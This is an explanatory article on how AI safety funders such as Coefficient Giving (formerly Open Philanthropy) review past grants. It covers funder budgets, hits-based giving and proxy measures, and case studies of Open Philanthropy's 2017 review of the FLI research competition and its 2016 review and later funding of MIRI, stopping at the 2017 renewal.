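# How AI safety funders evaluate their past grants

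## Who funds AI safety and when grants are reviewed

AI safety is the field that aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, either through human misuse or by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Its core is technical alignment research, which is research on how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. AI companies and governments pay for some of this work. Philanthropic funders pay for much of the rest, and since about 2015 they have made grants to individual researchers, university groups and small nonprofits. They also fund policy work and field-building, which means grants intended to bring people and institutions into the field rather than to produce a particular result.

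In a grant retrospective, a funder or an outside evaluator assesses what a grant produced and whether it was worth making, after the grantee has spent the money. Few AI safety funders publish them, partly because of how many people the funders employ, how fast their budgets are growing, and what they record as they go.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest AI safety funder. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by one of the smaller funders, keeps a running count of the whole field. Many of its numbers are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders also give to each other. Its figures for the main funders on 1 November 2026 were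 as follows.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | 75 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | no figure | $200M | 18 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M | 10 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | no figure | $100M | 11 |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M | 2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | 1 |
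| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M | 3 |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds in which part-time evaluators recommend how to spend money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since this year, from Moskovitz. It had twelve evaluators in 2026. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that finds most of its grantees itself. Manifund hosts public proposals and also gives individuals budgets to award at their own discretion, which is known as regranting.

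The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. It made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what Coefficient gave in 2025. The LTFF closed in August 2026, and its parent, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team.

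The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the hardest funder to compare with the others. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025 but gave only about $41 million that year to all causes (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). It has since made $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months (IT之家, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026), but it is unclear how much of that is for AI safety. The $250 million in the table is an estimate, and by November the Foundation had not published a list of its grants for "AI resilience", the programme that includes model safety.

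AI safety budgets are growing quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). So a large share of the money the field has received is too recent for anyone to review its results.

### The life of a grant

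Suppose a four-person lab approaches Coefficient Giving for $600,000 to fund two years of work on detecting deception in language models. The funder's *Grantmaking Process* describes the five stages the lab would go through.

An investigator talks to the lab and writes a short note to senior colleagues. This step may be skipped if the lab applied through an open call. The full investigation usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the lab's time. It covers the planned work, why it would matter, the difficulties the lab expects, and what the lab would do with grants of different sizes. The investigator then writes a fuller case for the approvers, who often decide within a week or two. A separate legal entity then does the due diligence and pays the grant. More than 99.5 percent of grants that the approvers pass are funded.

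Coefficient has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved one $10 million grant, for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation.

The investigator's write-up is probably the most valuable document for anyone who later reviews the grant, because it records what the funder expected before the result was known. Coefficient keeps the write-up internal but lists the grant in a public database, typically within a few months of the award and so usually before there is much to report. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* explains that, until mid-2025, most grants also had a page with a brief summary of the work. Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant before then. The database also has gaps. Manifund could not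 find Coefficient's largest AI safety grant there, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, months after the announcement.

During a grant, Coefficient Giving doesn't require formal written reports by default. Its grant investigator calls or sends a form, commonly every six months, though a small grant may get no check-in. Some grantees must file reports with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pays out certain grants and needs the reports for its own regulators. Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* advises grantees to spend minimal time on these reports, since Coefficient's staff typically don't see them or use them in renewal decisions.

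The only routine review of a past grant comes when the funder considers a renewal, which is a further grant to continue the same work. As the end date approaches, Coefficient Giving opens a new investigation, much like the original but with more attention to progress since then. One of its teams, apparently the one for farm animal welfare, asks applicants for their top accomplishments, evidence of progress towards the grant's goals, a budget and a list of new goals. The AI teams presumably ask for something similar.

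How soon funders review a grant depends on staff time. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that some organisations that perform well still have funding gaps because nobody has time to investigate their renewal or expansion.

Successful renewals leave some public record, but not much. When Coefficient announced $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, it said the amount was more than double its support over the previous four years and listed what Epoch would expand. It did not publish what its renewal investigation had found about those four years.

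If the funder declines to renew the grant, the lab might receive an exit grant, a final sum that gives it time to find other money or close in an orderly way, or it might just stop work. Databases of grants made do not record refusals, so an outsider cannot tell a refused renewal from a project that finished as planned. The five stages also do not include a kill criterion, which is a condition set in advance for ending the research.

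Other funders report on their grants in different ways. The LTFF used to publish payout reports that listed recent grants and the managers' reasons for each. EA Funds later set up a database with the grantee, amount and project summary, and said in *EA Funds has a public grants database* that the written reports had been excellent but time-consuming. The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports that include some assessment of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. Longview says in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it sends reports on its private funds only to donors, which lets those funds back riskier or confidential projects. SFF publishes its recommendations with the amounts. Manifund makes the original proposals public, which helps readers later compare the plan with the result.

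These mainly record what a funder chose to fund and contain much less about what happened afterward. The exceptions are the promised quarterly reports and perhaps Longview's private ones.

### What a retrospective can judge

Suppose the lab's two years are up and its method for detecting deception does not work. Whether the grant "failed" depends on the question.

- **Was the work done?** Yes. The lab hired the people it said it would hire, ran the experiments and published the negative result. A check-in call is enough to establish this.
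- **Was the work good?** Perhaps it was excellent. Someone has to read the papers to know, and that someone has to be able to tell a careful negative result from a botched experiment.
- **Did it reduce risk?** Possibly a little, if other researchers dropped a dead end sooner. It would be very hard to show.
- **Was the decision sound, given what the funder knew?** The outcome alone cannot settle this.

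If the investigator gave the method a one in ten chance of working, and thought a working method would be worth $20 million to the funder, the grant had an expected value of $2 million against a cost of $600,000. It was a good bet, even though the investigator thought it would most likely fail.

Evidence that one in ten was an unreasonable estimate would count against the decision. For example, another group might have already tried the same method and given up, which the funder could have learned with one phone call. A careless decision can also have a good outcome. A funder might give money to a friend without reading the plan, and the friend might abandon the plan and happen to find something useful.

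To judge a grant decision, a reviewer needs the original estimate, written down before the result was known. Without it, the reviewer has to reconstruct what was knowable at the time, which is difficult once the outcome is known. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post called the old Open Philanthropy grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for public reflection on what went wrong. The commenter was judging the outcome, which doesn't settle whether the grant was a mistake given the information Open Philanthropy had.

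In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the fund's outgoing lead explained that its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team under the old name would have started with a reputation it had not earned. If that is right, a donor who studies a fund's past grants learns mainly about the people who chose them, and has reason to check whether they still work there.

### Hits-based giving

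Many AI safety funders do not expect most of their grants to succeed. Under this approach, called hits-based giving, they accept many failures because they expect a few large successes to justify the whole portfolio. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says that most grants will return little or nothing and that "what pays for the portfolio is the occasional home run".

This makes a failure rate hard to interpret. For example, a good fund and a poor fund might each make 20 grants of equal size. Each of the good fund's grants has a 5 percent chance of a success worth 40 times its cost, and is otherwise worth nothing. On average the fund gets back twice what it spends (0.05 × 40 = 2). In the poor fund the chance is 2 percent, so it gets back only 0.8 times what it spends on average and would do better not to make the grants. But their expected failure rates are close, at 95 percent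 and 98 percent.

The chance that all 20 grants fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, for the good fund, and 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, for the poor one. Twenty failures are therefore less than twice as likely under bad judgement as under good, so they are only weak evidence of bad judgement. The LTFF made 20 grants in 2025. Over 800 grants, roughly the LTFF's lifetime total, the good fund would average 40 successes and the poor fund 16, a fairly clear difference if people could agree on what counts as a success. A low failure rate is not reassuring either, because a fund can achieve one by backing only safe projects with small returns.

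Coefficient Giving's favourite example of a hit is MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave MATS its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by students. The first cohort had five fellows. By early 2026, MATS ran several cohorts a year of around 100 people and reported that over 80 percent of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security. Alexander Berger tells this story in Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and adds that many of the grantees that later mattered most did not look important at the start.

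This small grant had a striking return, but Berger could pick it out because it had already succeeded. Judging the strategy also requires knowing how many similar grants failed.

### Why funders rely on proxies

The MATS figure also counts jobs, while the funder's ultimate goal is to prevent a catastrophe. A funder of malaria nets can compare deaths in districts that received nets with deaths in districts that did not. AI safety funders have no such comparison. If several decades pass without a disaster, the lab's research may have helped, someone else's may have, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. If a disaster does happen, some of the grants may still have made it less likely.

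Giving What We Can's donor guide, *Effective Altruism Funds*, recommends giving through specialist grantmakers, partly because impact is hard to measure. The advice is reasonable, but it leaves donors relying on the judgement of people whose results are hard to check.

Funders use proxies, things they can count and expect to go along with lower risk. For technical research, the obvious ones are papers and citations. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, reports 30 organisations and companies launched, $500 million in follow-on funding and 200 career transitions. Coefficient describes its own spending as a proxy for how many promising opportunities it is finding, but stresses that moving money is not the goal.

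Each of these measures can rise while risk stays the same. A paper can collect citations for a method that fails on more capable systems. A new hire on an AI company's safety team may have replaced an equally good candidate, in which case the grant's counterfactual impact (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it) may be small. When several funders paid for the same person's training, they also have to divide the credit, and the Shapley value is one formal rule for doing so.

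Follow-on funding has a particular weakness as a proxy in AI safety because it measures whether other funders were convinced, and the field has few other funders. Coefficient accounts for a little over 70 percent of the money in Manifund's full list for 2025, so a good part of a young organisation's next round may well come from Coefficient. If Coefficient also paid for the first round, the new funding mostly shows that Coefficient still holds its original view of the organisation.

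## Open Philanthropy's 2017 review of the Future of Life Institute grants

In April 2017 Open Philanthropy published a review of one of its early AI safety grants, a $1,186,000 contribution to a research competition that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had launched in 2015. FLI is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and at the time volunteers did most of its work. The review is unusual because Open Philanthropy's staff tried to work out which projects would not have existed without its money, as well as counting papers.

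### The 2015 competition

In January 2015, after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That month, FLI invited proposals for about $6 million of the money. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), FLI wanted work on making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable, and gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became much more capable than it was then. Proposals could come from law, economics and education as well as computer science. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $500,000, for up to three years.

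Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words. FLI invited the best applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and a panel ranked them and adjusted budgets where necessary. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 received grants.

Open Philanthropy took a close interest in the grants because it saw them as the first funding aimed explicitly at mainstream academic research on AI safety. GiveWell, one of the two organisations that created Open Philanthropy, published this reasoning in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Howie Lempel, a programme officer, read the first-round proposals with Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now chief executive of Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. After the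 panel met in late June, Open Philanthropy settled on $1,186,000, enough to cover every proposal the panel had placed among the strongest. FLI awarded $7.1 million in total, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), so Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth.

The extra money also eased a restriction on Musk's donation, which FLI had to spend evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. One-year projects used only first-year money, so funding them from the donation would have left part of the later years' budget unspent. Open Philanthropy could pay for short projects with its grant, and its staff persuaded many teams to spread their budgets over more years.

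In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it "very unlikely" that the competition would have funded the additional proposals without its grant. It saw the main risk as the research not proving useful. It promised to write publicly about the projects' progress, but did not expect to be able to judge their success confidently, because the main benefits lay in the long-term growth of the field. It did not forecast how many projects would go well, so its later reviewers had no number to compare with the results.

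### The four questions and the sorting of projects

By April 2017 the projects had been running for a year and a half. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), most of the judgements came from Lempel, who had by then left his post, and from Daniel Dewey. Dewey had helped FLI administer the competition and had since become Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. The review covered four questions:

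1. Did considering the grant let Open Philanthropy take part in the competition as it had expected, and what difference did its involvement make?
2. Did the competition bring the expected benefits, including growth of the field, and how good were the best, average and marginal projects?
3. Which projects did Open Philanthropy's contribution pay for, and how had they turned out so far?
4. What did Open Philanthropy learn about the process and about AI safety as a field?

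For the second question, the staff sorted projects into groups.

| Group | Projects | Open Philanthropy's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the field | 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| Other promising projects | 9 | It might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have happened without the competition |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | It probably would not have funded them directly, and at least some might have happened anyway |
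| Effective altruism community | 8 | The grantees were somewhat likely to pursue similar projects anyway |
| CFAR and SPARC | 2 | Likely to be valuable, and it had since funded both itself |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people at Open Philanthropy have ties to it. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning skills and ran a summer programme called SPARC.

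These groups add up to 29 of the 37 projects, or fewer if any groups overlap. Open Philanthropy did not explain why it left out the rest. Dewey may have had no view of them, or he may have thought they were weak and not wanted to say so in print.

Open Philanthropy had "relatively low confidence" in its picks of promising projects, and low confidence in its verdict on the policy projects, because nobody there had evaluated them in depth. Even so, its sorting of the projects is not very favourable to the competition. It described only nine projects as unlikely to have happened otherwise. Another 14 were in the policy and effective altruism groups, where it thought at least some of the work would have gone ahead anyway.

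### What Open Philanthropy's own money bought

Open Philanthropy began with the state of the competition when it decided to give. About eight of the 37 eventual winners were then "below the bar", meaning that they would not have been funded if FLI had received no more money and had left every other project's budget unchanged.

The staff then read the first-year reports from those eight projects. Six seemed to have gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. On the most generous reading, $1,186,000 paid for eight extra projects.

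But Open Philanthropy thought some of the eight would plausibly have been funded anyway, because the panel could have paid for them by cutting other grants. Cutting every budget by about a sixth would have kept all 37 projects within Musk's $6 million. The panel might well have done something like this, since applicants had already complained about a decision to shrink the average grant to fund more projects. In that case, Open Philanthropy's money mostly paid for somewhat larger budgets.

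Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it had been surprised by how little many of the projects cost. They ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected a single graduate student to cost. Its 2015 account partly explains the low budgets. FLI had advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to win, and Open Philanthropy suspected even then that pressure on budgets was one reason some strong teams withdrew.

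The shift from "very unlikely" in 2015 to a plausible alternative in 2017 makes this part of the review more believable, since the staff gave up some of the credit they had earlier claimed. The verdict that six projects went fairly well deserves less trust because the teams wrote the first-year reports themselves, and the Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) had warned them that continued funding would depend on satisfactory progress in those reports. Open Philanthropy also did not define "fairly well".

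Open Philanthropy also claimed credit for helping some proposals reach the second round. Near the end of the first round, when it raised the possibility of a grant, FLI let it give opinions on which proposals should continue. Amodei argued for 11 proposals, and ten advanced. Open Philanthropy had the impression that these ten would not have advanced without him, though it was not certain. Four of the ten won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn. Open Philanthropy could not tell which from its notes.

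Open Philanthropy thought it reasonable to attribute those four grants largely to its involvement. It did not report how many of the four were also among the eight projects below the bar. If all of them were, its money and advocacy together account for at most eight projects. If none were, they account for at most twelve. The gain from advocacy is probably smaller than four projects, because a proposal that wins funding in a competition with limited money usually displaces another. Amodei's contribution was then the difference in quality between the two.

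Dewey and Lempel took the four proposals' success in the second round as a sign that Amodei's presence had helped. Their success is weak evidence of this if he also had a say in the final choice. Dewey and Lempel's remarks about the panel's meetings suggest that he did, but do not establish it.

Lempel had reworked the budgets of several projects and passed on applicants' complaints about the process. He thought Open Philanthropy's participation had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth the substantial time he put in.

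### Papers and workshops

Open Philanthropy also repeated FLI's figures for the whole competition, which were 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or taken part in. It used these as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across AI safety ideas. It gave its own money little credit for them, because the competition would have gone ahead without it. Its proportional share of the papers, a sixth, would be about seven, but there is no particular reason to credit it with that share, because its money went either to the lowest-ranked winners or to topping up everyone's budget.

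The counts are only rough measures of what the grants produced. The grants had funded only 15 workshops, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), so most of the 87 were probably events that grantees only attended. The same report's list of the year's publications includes a technical report and a working paper, which are not normally peer-reviewed. The publication total also gives equal weight to very different work. One entry on the list is the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, a formal account of how a machine could work with a person to learn what that person wants. Another is a short workshop paper on the ethics of automated trading.

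FLI's later totals are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Its *2017 Annual Report* (2018) credits the grantees with 33 papers in 2017 alone, which should have brought the total to more than 70. Yet Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, quoted FLI's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna as saying that the round had supported "over 40 papers". She may have been using the older figure.

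Open Philanthropy also looked for effects that were harder to count. It thought that a 2016 workshop at a major machine learning conference, which the grant had supported, had helped to build the field. The organiser, Jacob Steinhardt, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. It also noted that Russell had pressed for language similar to FLI's in a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation, though it was unsure whether FLI's competition was directly linked to that call. DARPA, the US military research agency, had started a programme on explainable AI, but Open Philanthropy said it had no specific evidence that the competition had led to it. The review still left Open Philanthropy thinking that academics like Russell could influence government funders more than it had assumed.

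### Existing research under a new label

In the review, Open Philanthropy said it had become "somewhat more concerned" that researchers might describe their work as relevant to AI safety and then do what they would have done anyway, without trying to identify or solve open problems in controlling AI or making it reliable.

FLI had anticipated this problem in its 2015 guidance to applicants, which included a question from an imaginary researcher who hoped to repackage a mainstream AI project for the competition. FLI called this "fishing for money" and wrote that it would not fund such proposals, or renew any it had funded by mistake. Full proposals also had to explain how the project fitted into the applicant's existing research. Despite these rules, Open Philanthropy grew more concerned about repackaging, but it did not estimate how many of the 37 projects had this problem.

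Relabelling is hard to catch because the team still does the work and publishes competent papers, which is what a funder normally checks. But the grant changes only who pays for the research, so its counterfactual impact on that research is close to zero.

Stefano Ermon's group at Stanford shows how difficult this is to judge from outside. Several of its papers on FLI's list are about technical problems in probabilistic inference, such as estimating how many solutions a logical formula has. Ermon had openly proposed to develop inference methods with guaranteed accuracy, so he delivered what he promised. Open Philanthropy had picked out his project in 2015 as an example of a promising direction. But a publication list can't show whether his group would have written the same papers without the grant.

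Ermon won again in FLI's second round in 2018, this time for a project on value alignment, which is much closer to the core of AI safety. A field-builder would hope for this result, but the terms of the competition had also changed. The call for that round, the Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), required applicants to relate their work to AI that could outperform people at all cognitive tasks, or to explain why it was a necessary step towards making such AI safe. This probably made relabelling harder, but FLI said it made the change because other funders were concentrating on nearer-term problems. It left the wording of its rule against repackaging unchanged.

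### How far to trust the review

The people who evaluated the competition had helped run it. Dewey had administered it for FLI, Lempel was assessing the value of his own participation, and both were assessing Amodei, a colleague. In 2015 GiveWell had also disclosed that Dewey was a friend and former coworker of a staff member who took part in decisions about the grant, and that one applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several staff.

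An outside reviewer would have been more independent but would have known much less. Only someone involved could have reported that Amodei argued for 11 proposals and that ten were accepted. It might have been better for insiders to record the facts and for someone else to judge the projects.

FLI's staff also read the review before publication, while the two organisations were still working together. In May 2017, a month after the review came out, Open Philanthropy awarded FLI $100,000, mainly to help run another request for proposals, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*. It later renewed that support with $250,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy had noticed in 2015 that this kind of relationship was awkward, because FLI was expected to point out weak proposals as a partner while having reason to make the applicants look strong as a fundraiser. When Open Philanthropy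 read the first-round proposals, it found significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's estimate had implied.

The review's most serious weakness is that it leaves most projects unnamed. Open Philanthropy did this to avoid unfairly damaging anyone's reputation, and it probably made staff more willing to mention the two projects that had fallen behind. But outsiders can't check the judgements. Nearly a decade later, it would be very useful to know whether Dewey's four favourites turned out to matter more than the rest.

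The review also came too early to be a final assessment. The multi-year grants ran until August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015), so the longest projects were only about halfway through. Neither Open Philanthropy nor FLI seems to have published a later review of the same 37 projects. Open Philanthropy had at first assumed it would publish an in-depth review of how each grant performed, but by March 2018 it had developed a new framework for checking in on grants (Davis, *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, 2018).

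## Open Philanthropy's funding of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Open Philanthropy examined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) far more closely than any project in FLI's competition. In 2016 it had twelve experts read MIRI's work and formed strong reservations about the research, but still gave MIRI $500,000. It then made three larger grants and published less about its reasons each time.

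| Awarded | General support | Period | Published basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Technical review of five results |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Mainly one very favourable outside review |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Averaged votes of a committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Averaged votes of the same committee |

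The four grants total about $14.6 million. The first, which followed the only detailed review, was about 3 percent of that. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* also lists $150,000 for a separate project to help programmers retrain for AI safety work.

### The Agent Foundations agenda

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than humans, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon 2024), Yudkowsky soon decided this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to making such AI safe. In 2013 MIRI made technical research its main activity, under an agenda called Agent Foundations.

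An agent in this sense is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. MIRI thought that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how an agent should reason, and that anyone who built a very powerful agent without one would probably make serious mistakes. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* therefore called for ways to design agents that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. MIRI's researchers first tried to solve these problems in principle, assuming they had vast computing power. The work was mostly mathematics, and the staff had little hands-on experience of machine learning.

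Much of MIRI's research concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too long to work out. One of Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers gave the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who has drawn every logical conclusion, so the probability that this digit is 7 must be 0 or 1. But nobody knows the digit, and a sensible person would say 1 in 10. MIRI wanted a theory that gives this answer and makes the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1.

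In early 2016 MIRI had two partial solutions. One followed logical relations, so two statements that can't both be true never got probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other learned from patterns. After processing enough digits of pi, it would give a distant digit the same probability of being a 5 as a 3. The simplest ways to do these two things turned out to be incompatible.

Logical induction, which MIRI developed later that year, does both. It works like a betting market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the system's probability for the statement. As the system proves more statements, imaginary traders try to profit from bad prices. The prices pass MIRI's test if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the market kept pricing each of the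 ten possible values of a digit at 20 cents, a trader could sell one share in each for a total of $2, pay out $1 on the correct one, and do the same with the next digit. The market has to stop making this mistake to pass the test.

MIRI found an algorithm that produces such prices. It is much too slow for practical use, but it showed that the two kinds of good reasoning can be combined.

### How the 2016 review worked

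Open Philanthropy found MIRI unusually hard to evaluate because its research fell between academic fields and few outsiders had the background to judge it. Nick Beckstead, the programme officer who led the investigation, asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent four papers and one unpublished result, logical induction. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because the grant would mostly pay for more hiring. This also helped exclude older work that MIRI had done with Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers.

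Four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors took part in the review: Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah. Two of the four reviewed each paper. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep its logical induction result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it, after MIRI presented it to them in person.

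Separately, Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda would make AI safer. Beckstead, Dewey, the four advisors and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, then met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the work.

Before the papers went out, Beckstead asked Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, to predict how reviewers would respond. Soares later published his answers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviewers with their actual responses.

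| Paper | Subject | Chance Soares gave of a "good" review | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | Software that reasons about its own proofs | 10% | Technically impressive |
| Inductive Coherence | Probabilities that respect logic | 20% | Competent, but of limited interest |
| Asymptotic Convergence | Learning when feedback may arrive very late | 8% | One reviewer found gaps in the proofs, the other thought it added very little |
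| Optimal Predictors | Estimating answers that are too costly to compute | 25% | Very mixed |

Soares thought "meh" was the most likely response to three of the four papers, and overall he was about right. Open Philanthropy summarised the reviews as finding the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive.

He was less accurate about two of the papers. He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the Asymptotic Convergence result incorrect, but a reviewer found several problems in its main proof and suspected that fixing them would take considerable effort. MIRI then published clarifications. The HOL paper did much better than he expected. It addressed a problem that would arise if a program had to check that a new version of itself was safe before installing it. Gödel's theorems prevent a program from proving that its own logic is sound, so the paper built a tower of logical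 systems in which each level can be used to prove that the one below is sound. The outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

### What the reviews could show

MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time for the long conversations needed to understand its aims. Yudkowsky gave another reason in comments MIRI shared beforehand. He expected the ideas that eventually mattered for safe AI to be so simple that a reviewer would think they were obvious.

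If MIRI was right about this, a lukewarm review was almost no evidence against it. But any research group could use the same argument to dismiss criticism, and the praise for the HOL paper shows that an outsider could recognise difficult work without much help from MIRI.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes differing views on the HOL paper's value as safety research. One advisor called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. This advisor expected advanced AI to reason mainly by rules of thumb, so the problem the paper addressed would probably never come up. Another advisor thought the paper was about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed, such as the FLI proposals.

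Soares had a better complaint about the choice of papers. He had regarded Inductive Coherence and Asymptotic Convergence as two halves of a single result, interesting mainly because they were so hard to combine. Open Philanthropy did not send the reviewers another result on his list, about how agents can learn to predict each other, though he put its chance of a good outside review at more than 40 percent. That result drew on earlier work with Christiano, which may be why it was left out. So the reviewers probably didn't see the set of papers most likely to impress them.

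### The verdict

Open Philanthropy's first conclusion was that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on Agent Foundations. After talking to the advisors, it judged the total output under review comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

This was a harsh judgement on an organisation that had spent $1.65 million in 2015. It covered only the five results, which Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to choose partly by author, so it isn't a fair measure of everything MIRI did with the money. But MIRI had put these results forward as noteworthy, and a broader sample seems unlikely to have changed the comparison completely.

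Open Philanthropy's second conclusion, which it called particularly tentative, was that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it could fund. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems are based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, so the advisors' doubts on this point have held up.

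Soares traced the disagreement to two questions. He thought it would be much harder to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research had a better chance of changing what kind of advanced AI people would build first. Reviewing individual papers could do little to settle either question. Someone who agreed with him on both would have good reason to fund Agent Foundations even while companies were building a quite different kind of AI.

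Christiano had thought about these problems longer than the other advisors and was the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy took this as a reason to doubt its own verdict, since he might have understood something the others had missed.

### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

MIRI's budget was then about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy had considered giving it about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy rejected this mainly because it doubted the research. It thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year could be justified, and chose the figure it felt would best signal its attitude.

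Open Philanthropy decided to give something largely for reasons other than the papers. It credited MIRI with explaining in detail why an AI's goals might differ from what people want, when few others were writing about it. It also expected MIRI to draw more researchers into the field, and valued having some people in the field who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches. In May 2016 MIRI had announced a second agenda, focused on machine learning, which Open Philanthropy thought it might like better. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

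Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. After working hard to follow MIRI's argument for its core research, Open Philanthropy still wasn't convinced that the research was valuable.

It expected to renew the grant after a year and said it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth after two. To renew at that point, it would "likely need to see" at least one of the following:

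- a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the relevance of Agent Foundations
- impressive results from the machine learning agenda
- "new positive impact along some other dimension"

Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep renewing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's grant for more than two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable. This was unusually direct for a public grant page, but the condition was so broad that almost any good news could satisfy it, and Open Philanthropy did not say who would decide whether it had been met.

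### The 2017 renewal

Open Philanthropy made its next grant in October 2017, giving MIRI $1.25 million a year for three years. This was two and a half times the 2016 rate and not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had rejected the year before. It now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget.

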